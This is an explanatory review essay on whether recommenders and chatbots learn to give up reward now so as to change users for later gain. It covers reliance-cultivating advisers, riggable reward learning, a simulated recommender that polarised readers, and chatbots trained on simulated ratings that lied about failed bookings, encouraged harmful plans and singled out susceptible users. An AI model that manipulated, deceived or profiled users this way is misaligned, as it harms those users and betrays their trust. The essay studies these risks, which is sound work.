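Shorter horizons are not always safer, although Bob's example might suggest they are. Some earlier researchers recommended myopic systems to prevent influence, while others gave examples of influence by systems that look only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by showing that the horizon affects influence in three ways.

The most basic reason the horizon matters is that some kinds of influence take time. If a system needs ten steps to teach someone a difficult idea or talk them out of a conviction, but trains on five-step interactions, it can't carry out the plan during training and so can't learn that it works. A longer horizon can make more kinds of influence possible, but never fewer.

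Where influence is possible, a longer horizon gives the system more time to recover what it gave up, as with Bob.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, and Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with clickbait. A reader responds well to a misleading headline but then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and responds less to the next one. Suppose an ordinary story earns a reward of 5, clickbait earns 8, and the next item earns 1 from a disillusioned reader. A system that counts only one step picks clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 9 and showing two ordinary stories earns 10, so a system that counts both steps has no reason to start with clickbait.

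Clickbait is the reverse of an influence action, because the system gets more reward now but less later as a result of how clickbait changes the reader. It still counts as influence relative to ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked.

Lengthening the horizon can also lead to worse behavior. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that can either mislead people into clicking or gradually make them addicted. With a one-step horizon it uses clickbait, because addiction takes longer to create. As the horizon grows, addiction becomes the more rewarding strategy, and the recommender switches to it. An engineer who monitored only clickbait would see an improvement. Carroll and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

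Influence can also be worthwhile only for horizons of medium length. In another of the paper's examples, a user left alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually going below zero. This could describe a craze that the system starts and cannot abandon as it wears off. Over five steps, influence gives a total of 4 and leaving the user alone gives 5. Over six steps the totals are 10 and 6, and influence stays ahead up to fifteen steps, where the totals are 19 and 15. At sixteen steps it falls behind again, with 15 against 16. A designer who tested the system only with short and very long horizons would miss the problem.

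The best policy also depends on whether the horizon has a fixed end, like the last day of a subscription, or is a rolling window, in which the system looks H steps ahead afresh at every step. With a fixed end, the best policy for the clickbait reader is to show ordinary news until the final step and then clickbait, because no later step remains in which disillusionment could reduce reward. With a rolling window of two or more steps, the system always takes a later step into account, so it never shows clickbait. Bob is safest close to a fixed end. If he is natural with two steps left, leaving him alone yields a total reward of 20, compared with 0 for changing his preferences. With a rolling window of three steps, changing them is worthwhile on any day.

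Finally, a system's effective horizon can be longer than its design suggests. Carroll and colleagues point out that in 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but scored each candidate by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Suppose a recommender does this for Bob in sessions of three items. It doesn't plan ahead, and its current version doesn't influence natural Bob and shows influenced Bob what he likes. By chance, it has shown a conspiracy theory to a few people like natural Bob at the start of a session. Those sessions scored 100, compared with 30 for ordinary ones. When engineers retrain the predictor on this data, it gives the conspiracy theory the higher score, and the next version shows it to everyone like Bob.

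Carroll and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind amounts to a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the best policy for the long-term metric, even though each choice looks myopic. They concede that accurate predictions are hard to get and that users and content keep changing. Still, we should judge how far ahead a recommender effectively looks by the period its metric covers, not by the number of items it selects at once.

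### An adviser that cultivates reliance

Bob changes completely after one item, but in Oberman's model of an AI adviser the user changes gradually, and the system eventually has reason to stop changing them. The system changes the user's reliance ε, the share of behaviour that follows the advice, rather than their preferences, but the trade-off is the same, and Oberman solves it exactly.

In each round the adviser chooses between two messages. An *answer* is as helpful as possible, earns approval q, and builds no reliance. A *cultivating* message is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. It earns q − c and raises reliance by η(1 − ε), while reliance fades at the rate δ as before. With either message the adviser earns a further αε, because someone who already defers to it second-guesses it less and rates it more highly. The reward for a round is therefore

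approval for the message + αε.

A cultivating message costs c now. In the next round it is worth αη(1 − ε), and in each round after that its value shrinks by a factor of γ(1 − δ), partly through discounting and partly because reliance fades. Adding up these gains gives

γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

If we set ε to zero and ask when this sum equals c, we get the *patience threshold*

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

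An adviser with a discount factor at or below γ* does best to answer every time. Above it, at least one cultivating message pays for itself if reliance starts at zero. As reliance rises there is less left to gain, and the sum falls to c when reliance reaches the *stopping point*

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ).

Oberman proves that if reliance doesn't fade, an adviser above the threshold should send cultivating messages from the first round until reliance reaches ε̂, then answer in every round after that. Starting early makes sense because reliance built in the first round increases the adviser's reward in every later round.

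With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.1 and no fading, the threshold for γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.45 the adviser only answers. At γ = 0.55 it cultivates twice, bringing reliance to 0.19, before stopping. The stopping point rises to a reliance of 1/3 at γ = 0.6, 8/9 at γ = 0.9, and about 0.99 at γ = 0.99. A very patient adviser therefore stops cultivating only once the person follows its advice almost all the time.

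If reliance fades, the formula for ε̂ gives only an upper limit on where cultivation can be worthwhile. Oberman computed the best policy for four sets of parameter values. In one of them (η = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9), the adviser never stops cultivating, and reliance settles at two thirds. Like Bob, this user slips back whenever the system stops influencing them. But Bob, once influenced, enjoys the items that keep him that way, whereas Oberman's adviser has to give up c every round.

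Patience has the opposite effect in Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction, where people who heavily discount the future are more likely to become addicted. Oberman explains the contrast by who is planning, since an impatient consumer ignores the later harm of a habit and an impatient adviser ignores the later profit from it.

Even a patient adviser shouldn't cultivate reliance unless reliance raises approval (α > 0). If it does, and cultivating it means giving up no immediate reward, every adviser that gives the future any weight should do it. Oberman assumes that reliant people give higher ratings but doesn't measure this. The assumption is reasonable for a driver who has stopped checking the route, but dependent users might also become more demanding, or resent an assistant they can't do without.

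It is also unclear how reliance grows. *When not to help* (2025) describes an adviser whose user follows its advice with a probability that depends on how useful the advice has been. That probability rises when the advice corrects a mistake the user would have made, and also when the user ignores good advice and gets the answer wrong. It falls when the advice only confirms what the user would have done anyway. In this model, an adviser that looks ahead has a reason to keep quiet when the user is likely to be right, and flattery has no role. Whether a patient adviser would exploit its users or just avoid wasting their time depends on which model fits better, and that is an empirical question.

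### Resets and caps

Oberman also works out what two safeguards would do. A memory reset returns reliance to zero at fixed intervals, and a cap keeps it from exceeding a set level.

A reset works by leaving too little time for the later gains from cultivation to exceed the reward given up. With α = 1, c = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and reliance building more slowly, at η = 0.01, a cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session raises approval by 0.01 in each of the other 14 rounds. After discounting, this gain is worth about 0.097, less than the 0.1 given up, so the best policy never cultivates. In a 16-round session, the extra round raises the gain to about 0.102, so cultivating in the first round is worthwhile.

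The switch is sharp, but the adviser gains very little at that point. In the 16-round session, a single cultivating message raises its total reward by about 0.002 and a second would lower it, so reliance never gets above one per cent. An advantage that small would hardly affect a real training process. Without a reset, the same adviser would send 64 cultivating messages in a row and bring reliance to about 47 per cent.

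The safe session length depends heavily on how fast the adviser can build rapport. If η is 0.1 instead of 0.01, cultivation already gains the adviser more reward than it gives up in a three-round session. A company that chose 15-round sessions from one estimate of η would have no protection if the next model were ten times as engaging. The calculation also assumes that the reset brings reliance back to zero. But users still remember earlier sessions after the adviser's memory is wiped, so someone who trusted it yesterday may well begin today's session trusting it. Even where a reset removes the incentive to cultivate, it doesn't firmly limit how much reliance an adviser could build within a session if it cultivated for some other reason.

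A cap limits how much of the person's behaviour the adviser can direct at any time, whatever the adviser's policy. But if the cap allows at least one full cultivating message, it doesn't remove the incentive to cultivate up to the cap.

A low cap is also less reassuring than it sounds. Oberman shows that the value a person can lose through the adviser's current hold on them is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5 per cent, this bound is 5, half the maximum possible value of 10. The bound is a worst case, but small pushes do add up over a long relationship.

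Neither safeguard undoes what has already happened. In one of Oberman's examples, the person is in a good situation and the adviser keeps pushing them towards an irreversible bad one, as if urging them to sell their house. With reliance held at 5 per cent, they have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the bad situation in each round, but only about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it for sixty rounds. A reset doesn't help either if the adviser can rebuild some reliance in every session. Neither measure restores skills that have decayed from disuse. For example, resetting a navigation app doesn't restore a driver's ability to find the way home.

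Oberman acknowledges that both safeguards have drawbacks. A cap limits good advice as much as bad, and an assistant that forgets everything after 15 rounds is less useful to someone with a long project.

### Choices that are worse by every standard

Influenced Bob at least approves of what the system does to him. Real-time reward can also favour an action that *both* versions of a user reject. Carroll and colleagues give this example:

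| Who judges | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial user | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced user | 25 | 20 |

Each version of the user prefers, by a margin of 5, that the system do nothing. But influence moves the user into the second row, where all the numbers are higher, and doing nothing moves them back to the first. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the user nine times and then doing nothing at the last step earns 185. The system gives up 5 at every step but the last to stay with a user who gives higher scores. Some people rate everything more generously than others, and this system would turn its users into generous raters even if they all objected. Comparing the totals assumes that a 20 from one version of a person can fairly be said to outweigh a 5 from another.

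A similar result holds for systems that are still learning what they should maximise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the parent says "banker", the child's reward function becomes one that easily yields 10, while "doctor" leads to one that yields only 1. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career the child ends up with.

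Asking the father scores higher than asking the mother under both reward functions, by 10 to 9 under the banker's and by 1 to 0 under the doctor's. But a child who maximises the reward function it will eventually have asks the mother, because it then scores 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would give it a score of 1 as a doctor. The child gives up one point under either reward function in order to choose which one it will have.

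Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent in a small grid world with the same structure. Money, worth 10 to a banker, was directly north of the starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, was directly south. Every move reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. Instead, it learned to walk to the mother first, hear the answer she always gave, and then fetch the money, which earned it 9.5. Going straight north would have scored higher under either reward function, and the detour served only to make the banker's reward function the official one.

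They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. They prove that if the process isn't riggable, the best policy never accepts a guaranteed loss according to every candidate reward function. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a loss. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But they also prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the best policy does accept such a loss. Adding the penalty for asking the mother is a relabelling of this kind.

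A riggable process can also make it worthwhile to learn nothing. In another version of the grid world, both parents would say doctor. An agent that asks neither parent stays undecided between the two careers, so it can count half the value of the money, for a nominal score of 4.9. If it asked, it would be committed to being a doctor and could gain at most 1. The trained agent avoided both parents and took the money, which is worth −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

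In these examples the agent chooses whom to ask, or whether to ask at all, without changing anyone's mind. The parents therefore correspond to two possible answers from one user. A recommender that shows Bob its recommendations for a month and then asks what he wants is in the child's position, because what it showed him determines which answer it gets. Armstrong and colleagues think the problem is hard to avoid, since a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

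## Do learning algorithms find such policies in simulation?

The break-even calculation for Bob assumes that the system already has a model of how he reacts and changes. A learning algorithm has to learn this, and it may never encounter the later reward that would make the sacrifice worthwhile. Three experiments, from 2020, 2023 and 2024, tested whether learning algorithms find that reward. In the first two, some gave up immediate reward for a later gain. The third produced chatbots that manipulated simulated users, but it doesn't show that they gave up any immediate reward to do so.

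### Myopic learners that invest anyway

Engineers might try to prevent influence by making the system myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise a system's performance, and *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had. Myopia should keep the incentive to change users hidden. They tested whether it does on two tiny problems, which they call unit tests.

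In one simulation, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance from the next expected loss. This tradeoff has the same structure as Russell's argument about predictable users, but the simulation has no users.

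The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating earns 0.5 less now and 1 more at the next step, so a system that looks ahead should cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so their learners should always have defected.

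With ordinary training, learners that counted only their present reward almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which tunes many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still counted only its present reward, and the tuning procedure scored it only on the last step of each interval. Yet in large populations, cooperation became common, and learners in the prediction test began to predict more than 0.5. These failures were more frequent with larger populations and shorter intervals.

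The reward table explains why. A learner that keeps cooperating earns 0 at every step. One that switches to defecting earns ½ once and −½ from then on, so the procedure soon overwrites it. The procedure keeps copying learners whose earlier behaviour lets them earn more now, even though no single learner is optimising for future reward.

An agent can also learn such a policy without a population. Krueger and colleagues gave the same test to Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, again with a discount factor of zero. The agent mostly repeats itself, so it usually cooperates just after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defects just after defecting, when the reward is −½. The estimates therefore mix the effect of the action with the effect of the situation, which makes cooperation look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs that started with one invented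 memory of defecting for a bad reward and a first state that counted as cooperation, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. Without those starting conditions, every agent learned to defect.

Setting the discount factor to zero therefore protects less than it appears to. A team could leave the reward function unchanged, add a standard tuning tool, and get a system that gives up reward now for later gain.

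### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up ½, but the resulting gain goes to the next learner in that copy. A lone defector among cooperators receives ½ at every step, while the cooperators receive at most 0, so the tuning procedure now copies the defector.

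In the unit tests, this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached about 20 per cent in populations of ten with an interval of one step. None of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

The remedy did much worse on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic, and they visit more or less often depending on how much that article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks, and Krueger and colleagues ran it twenty times with population-based training and twenty times without.

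Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training was associated with more change only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners can't pick up the incentive.

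Context swapping had no clear effect on the rate or extent of these changes. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site start out the same but become different over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same behaviour works in every copy, so a learner loses nothing by moving. On the news site, a learner that has adapted to one audience is moved to another whose preferences have become different. Real users differ from the start, so context swapping would probably work no better on a real platform.

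The news site is weaker evidence of influence actions than the unit tests are. Krueger and colleagues say that users change there "by construction", since every article at the top raises interest in its topic. They measured how far users changed, but not whether the recommender passed over an article more likely to be clicked. A recommender that always showed people their favourite topic would also narrow their interests, without giving up any reward. The results also held only if the audience started out evenly mixed and its make-up changed faster than individual interests did.

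A system can also give up reward now and gain more later without changing anyone's preferences, by affecting which users stay. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who stay until they meet an item they dislike. One type likes item A with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.1, while they like item B with probabilities 0.79 and 0.81. Item B is the better choice for the first round, because users like it with an average probability of 0.80, compared with 0.525 for A. But always showing B yields an average of 4.01 liked items per user, while always showing A yields 9.55, because the users who tend to like A stay for a long time.

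Under that policy, the share of users who like what they see would rise from 52.5 per cent in the first round to about 87 per cent in the second. This would happen because most of those who disliked A had left, but someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the platform had changed its users' tastes. Distinguishing the two requires records that follow individual users.

### A recommender that polarised its readers

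The clearest simulated case of a recommender giving up clicks to change people comes from Kasirzadeh and Evans. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a reader, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Its discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost in full. The recommender's record contains only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of them the reader clicked. It trained on five readers, who differ in how likely they are at first to click on each kind of article:

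| Reader | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, one rule lets recommendations change readers. When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, and the reverse happens for right-wing readers. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research in which seeing a lot of content from the other side often made people more partisan. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75 because a reader who clicked on every article from their own side seemed unrealistic.

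They trained the recommender with Q-learning and then observed it for 10,000 episodes with each reader. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of reader it had. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these readers click only one time in ten. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. With right-wing readers, it followed the same pattern with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped.

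The first phase is exploration, but exploration can't explain the second phase, because the recommender had already identified the reader's political side by then. Each right-wing article shown to the strongly left-wing reader loses at least 0.3 clicks on average, and the only return is that the reader becomes more partisan.

The centrist reader acts as a control. The polarising rule doesn't apply to centrists, and the recommender kept showing them articles close to what they already liked. If the algorithm had simply learned to switch sides halfway through, it would have done so with centrists too. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested four readers who were not in the training population. Two were more extreme than any reader in training, and two had little interest in centrist articles. All three phases appeared again, so the policy was not specific to the five readers used in training.

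Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the polarising strategy with a crude baseline that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then always uses the source with the best average so far. The baseline got a similar number of clicks. They find this more concerning, because repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy even though a policy with no plan to polarise anyone did about as well. The result could equally reassure a platform, which would seem to lose little by giving the strategy up.

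Neither interpretation is quite safe, because the baseline polarises readers too. About a third of its random picks come from the side the reader opposes. If the polarising factor were always 1.1, those picks would raise the strong left reader's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.40 to about 0.55 before the baseline had settled on a source. The baseline doesn't exploit user tampering, since its rule would be the same if articles had no effect on readers' preferences, but some of its clicks still come from polarisation it causes by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would get if it never showed readers articles from the side they oppose.

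The choice of algorithm also limits the result. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and is closer to what large platforms would run, might have settled on a harmless policy even where a tampering one earned more reward. They leave testing the deep version to later work.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

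A chatbot can affect a user in many more ways than a choice among three news sources allows. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. A second language model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In every round of training, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations served as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. There were four settings:

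- **Therapy.** A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and rates the chatbot highly for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** A booking tool fails, and the user dislikes errors but can't see this one. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of booking at all.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something risky. Users who try it enjoy it, and may then rate later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
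- **Politics.** A user asks about a political issue. The chatbot learned to agree, however extreme the user's view.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to prevent it in the therapy setting. In the booking setting, filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful stopped the lying, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking.

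Williams and colleagues also tested a mixed population in the therapy setting, where it is least plausible that all users reward bad advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background notes and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving other users suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

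The chatbot learned whom to exploit even when the notes didn't say that a user was gullible. In one variant, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit users who liked red. In another, the opening message didn't distinguish the two groups, so the chatbot had to identify susceptible users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned the same kind of profiling.

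The chatbots may not have given up any immediate reward. The main therapy and politics conversations lasted one turn, so there was no later reward to gain, and the chatbot said what earned the best rating at once. In the booking setting, the lie also pleased the user immediately.

The advice setting comes closest to an influence action. Conversations there had two turns, and the first reply could lead the user to do something that affected how they rated the second. But training used the average rating over both turns, which can rise without any sacrifice on the first. For example, ratings of 5 and then 9 have a higher average than two ratings of 6, but so do ratings of 8 and then 9, and only the 5 gives up reward on the first turn. Williams and colleagues report that users took the risky action much more often after training. They do not report that the first reply earned a lower rating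 than honest advice would have.

Their wording fits this reading. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", a term they think suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what a person values.

Williams and colleagues also let one chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In one case it reasoned that it should validate a drug user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Training had never rewarded this chatbot for a user's return, although the reasoning sounds like planning for later reward. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Here it would be a poor guide to whether the chatbot was giving up any reward.

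In a 2024 study, training over as many as ten turns did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. The researchers attributed this to unstable training and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. Methods have improved since. *UserRL* (2025) trained assistants over many turns with simulated users and found that some did better with real people than with simulated ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) took the reward directly from the simulated user, which produced better assistants than using a separate model to judge the replies. The 2024 result is therefore weaker evidence of safety now. But higher performance or satisfaction doesn't by itself show whether an assistant satisfied its users' existing preferences or changed them.

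### Users who change as the designer decides

In all three experiments, the researchers decided how the simulated users react and change, which is a weakness. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, seeing an article always increases interest in its topic. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, opposing articles always make partisans more partisan. Williams and colleagues told the model playing a susceptible overspender that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". They concede that it is unrealistic for risky actions to lead to better ratings.

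The experiments still support the conditional claim that if users change in a way that makes a sacrifice worthwhile, some learning algorithms will learn to make it. The designers created the opportunity, but nobody told Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender to find out which side a reader was on, show that reader the other side's articles and then switch back. Williams and colleagues can further defend their simulated users by pointing to the 2 per cent result, which requires only a few real people to reward bad advice.

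In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing a right-wing article to the strong left reader at the start gives up 0.3 of a click. To make up for this over the 29 remaining steps, the article has to raise the chance of a click at each step by about 2.6 per cent of its value, from 0.40 to just over 0.41, and the increase has to last. With only ten recommendations in all, the figure would be about 8 per cent. These are small changes for a simulation, but a single article might well have less effect on a real reader, or an effect that fades by the next day, and training on simulated users can't settle whether it does.

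Later simulations gave users different rules and got different results. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) puts opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader who starts at x₀ and clicks on everything, while the platform keeps recommending articles at u₀, ends up at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀,

where η measures how strongly the original opinion persists. With η = 0.25, a reader who starts at −1 and sees only articles at 1 ends up at 0.5. A reader who gradually clicks less and less drifts all the way back to −1. Bob reverts too, but there the system decides when to stop, and here the reader does. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to people who also influence one another.

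Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, also found that the outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. In their simulations, many kinds of content did not change users' opinions, and some starting distributions of opinion were more prone to polarisation than others. Viral content reduced polarisation. A learning algorithm in such a simulation might find no way to increase its total reward by changing most users' opinions.

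Real people can also stop responding to influence that worked at first. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) had 20 people drive 30 times alongside a computer-controlled car in each of two simulated settings. Three methods for controlling the car all initially made people slow down on a highway or give way at a junction, but only one kept its effect over repeated encounters. A policy trained on a user who always responds the same way could lose its effect on real people, as two of the methods did, but the third method's lasting effect is a reason not to rely on people adapting.

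Researchers now often simulate users with language models instead of equations. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a profile based on a real person's past behaviour and a memory of recent choices, and a language model uses both to pick items. Researchers don't have to specify a fixed amount by which an article raises interest, but they still decide how much of the profile stays fixed, and the simulated user's preferences may not change as a person's would. *MIMESIS* (2026) found that ordinary language models acting as users can substantially distort how difficult an interaction is. Assistants trained against its own simulator, which learned from human conversations, did better with nine other simulated users than assistants trained against GPT-5.5. Williams and colleagues used ordinary language models of an earlier generation.

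Other recent simulations reward influence directly, so they don't test whether a system would learn to influence users without that reward. The recommender in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) earns reward for bringing opinions close to a chosen target. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained small language models to change another model's beliefs, and they also became more persuasive to models they had not trained with. A more direct test of influence actions would reward only clicks or ratings, use simulated users whose preference changes match records of real people, and repeat the training with those changes switched off. If the system trained with preference changes got worse early reactions than the other system from the same users, but earned more from them later, exploration or users leaving could not explain the difference.

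## Do deployed recommenders and chatbots do this?

Simulations show that some learning algorithms will give up reward to change a user, provided the designer has built a user whom it pays to change. For a company's system to do the same to real people, four things would have to be true:

1. The operator rewards the system for what users do later, not only for the next click.
2. What the system shows people changes what they want or believe.
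3. Training or testing favoured the system's policy because that change raises reward.
4. The policy gave up immediate reward to bring the change about.

There is plenty of public evidence that operators reward their systems for users' later behaviour, but very little that these systems give up reward now to change users' preferences. The first doesn't establish the second, because a platform may bring people back next month simply by showing them good videos. Evidence that a feed changes its readers' preferences wouldn't establish it either, because the change may be accidental.

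### Rewarding the next visit

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, trains part of its recommender to bring people back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which the company has fully launched. Eight models predict how a user will respond to each video, for instance by watching it, liking it or following its creator, and a learned policy sets how much each prediction counts in the ranking. The policy is trained mainly to shorten the gap between sessions. Its discount factor is 0.95 per session, so a gap fourteen sessions ahead still counts for about half as much as the present one. Training also rewards immediate watch time and interactions, but a policy could score higher overall by giving up some of these now if users then returned sooner in later sessions.

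After 100 days of live testing, people were opening the app 0.45 per cent more often than under the older method. That method searched for ranking weights in a different way, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from looking further ahead. Cai and colleagues compared far-sighted and myopic versions of their algorithm only in a simulator, where users took an average of 1.96 days to return with the far-sighted version (discount factor 0.9) and 2.00 days with the myopic one (discount factor zero).

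A later Kuaishou system comes closer to cultivating its users. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, rewarded a recommender for moving viewers from clicking on a streamer to following them, and then to sending them paid virtual gifts. The system's record of each viewer-streamer pair includes how long the viewer has watched and how many gifts they have sent. Li and colleagues tested the system on a live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, with more than 20 million users in the treatment group. Revenue rose by 39 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60), and the number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5 per cent.

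When a viewer becomes attached to a streamer, the platform earns money from that change, much as a cigarette company does when someone starts smoking. But the system could also have raised revenue by finding viewers who were already willing to pay, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Li and colleagues' results don't show a sacrifice either. In their simulator, the click rate was 59 per cent with an ordinary ranking model and 50 per cent with the long-run system, while sessions grew from about 2 requests to 13. The lower rate may not mean that the system gave up clicks for longer sessions, because its average includes about eleven extra requests that users of the ordinary model never reached, and people may click less late in a session. For the live-streaming test, they report followers, gifts and revenue but no click rate.

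Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, is currently more cautious about losing immediate engagement. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) add rewards for what a user does after seeing an item, such as saving or downloading related images. They choose the weights on these rewards so that immediate engagement stays level while measures of user return improve.

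One of these rewards directly favours widening people's interests. If a user engages with an image unlike their established interests, the image counts double in training. In the live test, the share of weekly users who engaged in two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18 per cent. Saves on the home feed rose by 0.42 per cent and clicks by 0.32 per cent. So Pinterest rewards its system for broadening what people do on the site, and on average this increased engagement right away. Individual recommendations may still have lost clicks, which averages can't show.

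### Early losses followed by gains

Engineers also choose between versions of a product, and this can favour influence even if the ranking model itself is myopic. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Participants agreed that platforms care most about outcomes over a quarter or a year, but typical experiments last between three days and three months. Large platforms run at least 10,000 such experiments a year and keep the versions that score well, a little like the tuning procedure that made Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners cooperate.

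If this process often produced influence actions, many changes would look bad at first and good later. Sigerson and colleagues found that the direction of an effect rarely reverses. In 95 per cent of 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months. But the workshop also gave a reason not to rely too heavily on such figures. Teams usually stop a test that is going badly, so nobody finds out whether the loss would have turned into a gain. Stopping early also makes it harder for influence that lowers reward at first to survive testing.

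One platform discards the first few days of data on a new version because people often react to novelty. If the new version lost clicks in those days and later regained them by changing its users' preferences, the discarded data would contain the loss.

Reversals do happen, mostly when a platform changes how much the quality of content counts. Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
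|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed quality signals, including one against clickbait, for some users | Activity up after one month | Activity down after two years |
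| Bing deliberately made search results worse | People worked harder to refine their searches | People came back less often |

The YouTube and Facebook notification cases are the best evidence of a real sacrifice in a deployed product. In each case, the company lost engagement at first, stuck with the change, and ended up with more engagement than it would have had otherwise. If users came to trust the feed or the notifications more, all three parts of an influence action are present. But the gain might also have come from keeping users who would otherwise have left, which requires no change in preferences. Either way, people at the company made the choice, and most users would probably approve of it. These cases show that the trade-off exists on real platforms, but not that a learning algorithm found it, let alone a harmful version of it.

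### What exposure changes

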